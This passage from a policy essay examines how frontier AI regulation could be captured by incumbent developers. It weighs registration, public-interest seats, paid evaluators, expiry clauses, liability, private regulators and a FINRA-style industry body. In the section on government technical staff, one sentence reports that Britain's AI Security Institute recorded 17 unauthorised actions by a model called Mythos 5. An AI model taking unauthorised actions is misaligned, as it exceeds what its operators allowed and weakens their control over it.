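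Companies can get around this by talking to officials before a draft exists, or by phoning them, as Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly did in May 2026. A useful record would have to include calls from executives, so it would depend on officials to write them down. Publication also gives the most help to companies with the staff to read everything, since a start-up with no policy staff may never open a 200-page draft.

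Officials need some information that shouldn't be public. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government. Developers would report in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about the risks, but they wouldn't have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so the government could quickly stop its sale by suspending the registration.

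If every developer submitted such filings, officials could compare companies' accounts instead of relying on whoever came to the meeting. But officials could also abuse their power by suspending a competitor's registration to keep it out of the market. Hadfield's own history of registration includes medieval guilds, whose registers helped control who could enter a trade.

### Seats for challengers and the public

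In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy, which they called tripartism. A public-interest group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. If an official did the company a favour, the group would see it and could sue. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

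The drafting of the EU code of practice fell well short of equal access, because civil society groups could comment but only developers had their own workshops with the drafters. A group that can't see the companies' evidence can't effectively dispute a claim that a test is too expensive.

Challengers need their own seats, because a safety group may support a rule that hurts them. One seat for "small developers" probably isn't enough, since a well-funded laboratory near the frontier and volunteers who publish open models want different things, and the laboratory may soon be an incumbent itself. Money can also influence who speaks for the public. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm shows how much a developer can give to a group that shares its views. Any group with a formal seat should therefore at least have to name its donors.

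### Officials who can check what companies tell them

A government with its own technical staff can find things a company might not volunteer. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recorded 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues for private regulators but concedes that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people.

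Keeping such people is expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Officials on lower pay may be thinking about their next job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. For a year or two after officials leave, the government could bar them from joining a company they had regulated. This would weaken the incentive to please future employers, but it would also deter engineers who can't easily find similar work elsewhere.

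Limits on hiring from industry also have drawbacks. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. Ball suggests milder limits for private regulators. Their staff might have to sell any shares in AI companies, and people who had recently worked in the industry couldn't sit on the board. The law could also cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.

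### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

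The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Auditors' work is also easier to check when the result can be measured again in an agreed way, as with smoke, than when two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Even so, random assignment and a central fund would be worth trying in AI. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers of the largest developers but let each developer hire its own, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have let evaluators certify themselves.

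Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. If evaluators in both states examined the same models, researchers could compare how often each state's evaluators found problems.

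Evaluators also have reasons to seek rents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the White House accord for requiring outside auditors without saying who is qualified or what independence means, which could let a firm audit safety controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. The criticism is sound, but a law requiring auditors to be accredited would protect Schellman from competitors and probably raise audit prices. Desai does warn against making the process too expensive for smaller developers. Paying evaluators from a fund that developers pay into in proportion to revenue would help keep audits affordable for them.

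### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date makes officials look at a rule again, and an expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Congress set end dates for the Civil Aeronautics Board in a 1978 law. The board lost its control over routes at the end of 1981 and closed at the start of 1985.

In Tullock's model, an expiry date doesn't reduce lobbying by itself. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year for ten years to whichever of two firms wins it, and r is 1. Ignoring interest, the firms together spend half of the $100 million prize, or $50 million. If the rule expires after five years, they spend $25 million on the first contest and another $25 million on the renewal. But at the renewal, rule-makers can use five years of evidence, and challengers that didn't exist the first time can take part.

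Expiry also gives officials another opportunity to extract concessions, and a useful safety rule may lapse because Congress is busy. Requiring a review without setting an expiry date avoids the risk of a lapse, but legislators can bias the review in advance. The FRONTIER Act's review, for example, allows an official to raise the coverage thresholds but not to lower them.

### Liability in place of prior approval

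If the government relied on liability, developers could release models without approval but would have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness. They would have fewer detailed rules to influence, because judges and juries would decide, after harm had occurred, what counted as careless.

Ball thinks relying on lawsuits works badly when customers misuse a frontier model. Only about half of the compensation awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims, and judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI would set the first standards. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm in America, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little wrong.

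Liability can therefore hurt incumbents more than challengers. A company with $50 million also has less to fear from a $1 billion disaster than Google does, because it can't pay more than it has. Developers of open-weight models are an exception. Ball expects courts to hold them liable no matter how careful they were, since a developer can always put stronger safeguards on a closed model.

Companies can lobby for exemptions from liability, but Liccardo (2026), a member of the US House, would make them earn one. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* proposes that CAISI identify the industry's best safety practices and that models meeting them be protected from liability under state law. Liccardo hopes this will give safer developers "a decisive regulatory advantage" over their competitors. That advantage is a rent, but developers would have to win it partly by making safer models,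 so less of their spending would be waste in Tullock's sense. They would also have reason to persuade CAISI that their existing practices are the best.

### A public agency or private regulators

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. An agency responsible for competition would have to consider how a safety rule affects challengers, which a regulator responsible only for safety might ignore. Courts and Congress could also review its decisions more easily than the improvised steps officials took in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release.

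Ball doubts that a central agency would serve the public well. In Ball's view, technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, but lawyers, doctors and other professions threatened by AI would press the agency to restrict it. Congress might also underfund the agency, as it has underfunded the bureau that enforces chip export controls.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would instead license several private regulators. A developer could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm done by people who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their legal protection. A careful developer would avoid a lax regulator, because it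 could lose its own protection if the regulator ignored a careless competitor's violations.

The threat of revoking a regulator's licence is weaker if all the frontier developers choose the same regulator. Revocation would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might decide that it couldn't go that far. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument. If small developers can't afford certification, it could also help incumbents win customers, much as uncertainty about Europe's privacy law helped Google.

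### Regulatory markets

Ball took the idea of competing private regulators largely from Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee. In Hadfield and Clark's version, called a regulatory market, every covered developer must hire a licensed private regulator. The government sets the required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than other tools already do. The private regulators compete to find the best and cheapest ways to test whether models meet it.

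Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, because they can afford experts and would lose all their business if the government revoked their licence. But they have a reason to please the developers who pay them, so the argument depends on the government noticing when a regulator is too lenient.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how the government should reward these regulators. In its model, a private regulator can be thorough or lax. A thorough one pays 1 unit more and has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax one catches none. Companies see which type they face before deciding how careful to be. In the most interesting case, they act safely under a thorough regulator and recklessly under a lax one.

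Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay 1.2 units for each company that a regulator oversees. A "bounty" pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive always pays, unless the regulator misses an unsafe company that it should have caught. The regulator's profits are as follows:

| Payment | Thorough regulator, safe companies | Lax regulator, reckless companies |
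|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

If a regulator is paid a bounty for catching violators, being thorough deters companies from breaking the rules and leaves it with nobody to catch, so it does better by being lax. A thorough regulator paid under the vigilant incentive earns 1.2 and spends 1, which makes being thorough profitable.

In simulations where regulators and companies copied whoever was doing best, bounties changed almost nothing. Vigilant incentives made both thorough regulators and safe companies much more common, although some regulators still became lax and some companies reckless. A government regulator with the same 60 percent detection rate deterred more recklessness, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were too small to justify it. The regulatory market did better on average when nobody knew how large the risks were. That advantage mattered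 much less if an AI disaster would do great harm to outsiders.

Bova and colleagues say they didn't model capture, and a small inducement could change their result. In the table, the thorough regulator is only 0.2 units better off than the lax one, so a developer could tempt it to be lax by offering more than that. The promise of more business might be enough, without a bribe. The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover violations that the private regulator missed. A government with the expertise to do that reliably would have less need for private regulators.

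### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Other models would be exempt.

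Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, leaders of rival labs and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Musk called the proposal thoughtful, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

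FINRA's record is not very encouraging. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and has the SEC's backing, while a new AI body might have neither.

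Thomas offers the most detailed plan for preventing capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three on the board of the rule-writing body, and developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each having a seat. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. A government supervisor could require the body to write a rule on a given subject, and could write the rule itself if the body failed to.

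Parts of this plan could still favour incumbents. A new independent member would need the support of most industry members as well as most independent ones, so industry members could block any candidate. Employees on loan from the developers would sit on the committees that draft the rules. Google also sells computing power, so the levy wouldn't remove its financial leverage entirely. Companies that only deploy open-weight models would have no part in the body, although the supervisor would set rules for them.

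Thomas fixes one serious weakness in Hassabis's proposal, which would let the new body choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. If incumbents controlled that body, they could set the threshold just low enough to include a challenger about to undercut them. Thomas would leave that decision to the government supervisor, because the threshold determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules.

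The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up an AI standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

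A voluntary body can't forbid anyone to release a model, so it is a weak barrier to entry at first. But Thomas expects developers who join early to gain a "first-mover advantage in setting norms" that would probably survive once the government recognised the body. Challengers would then have to follow standards that three competitors had written. Publishing the draft standards and giving challengers a vote before the launch would reduce this advantage and cost the three companies very little money.
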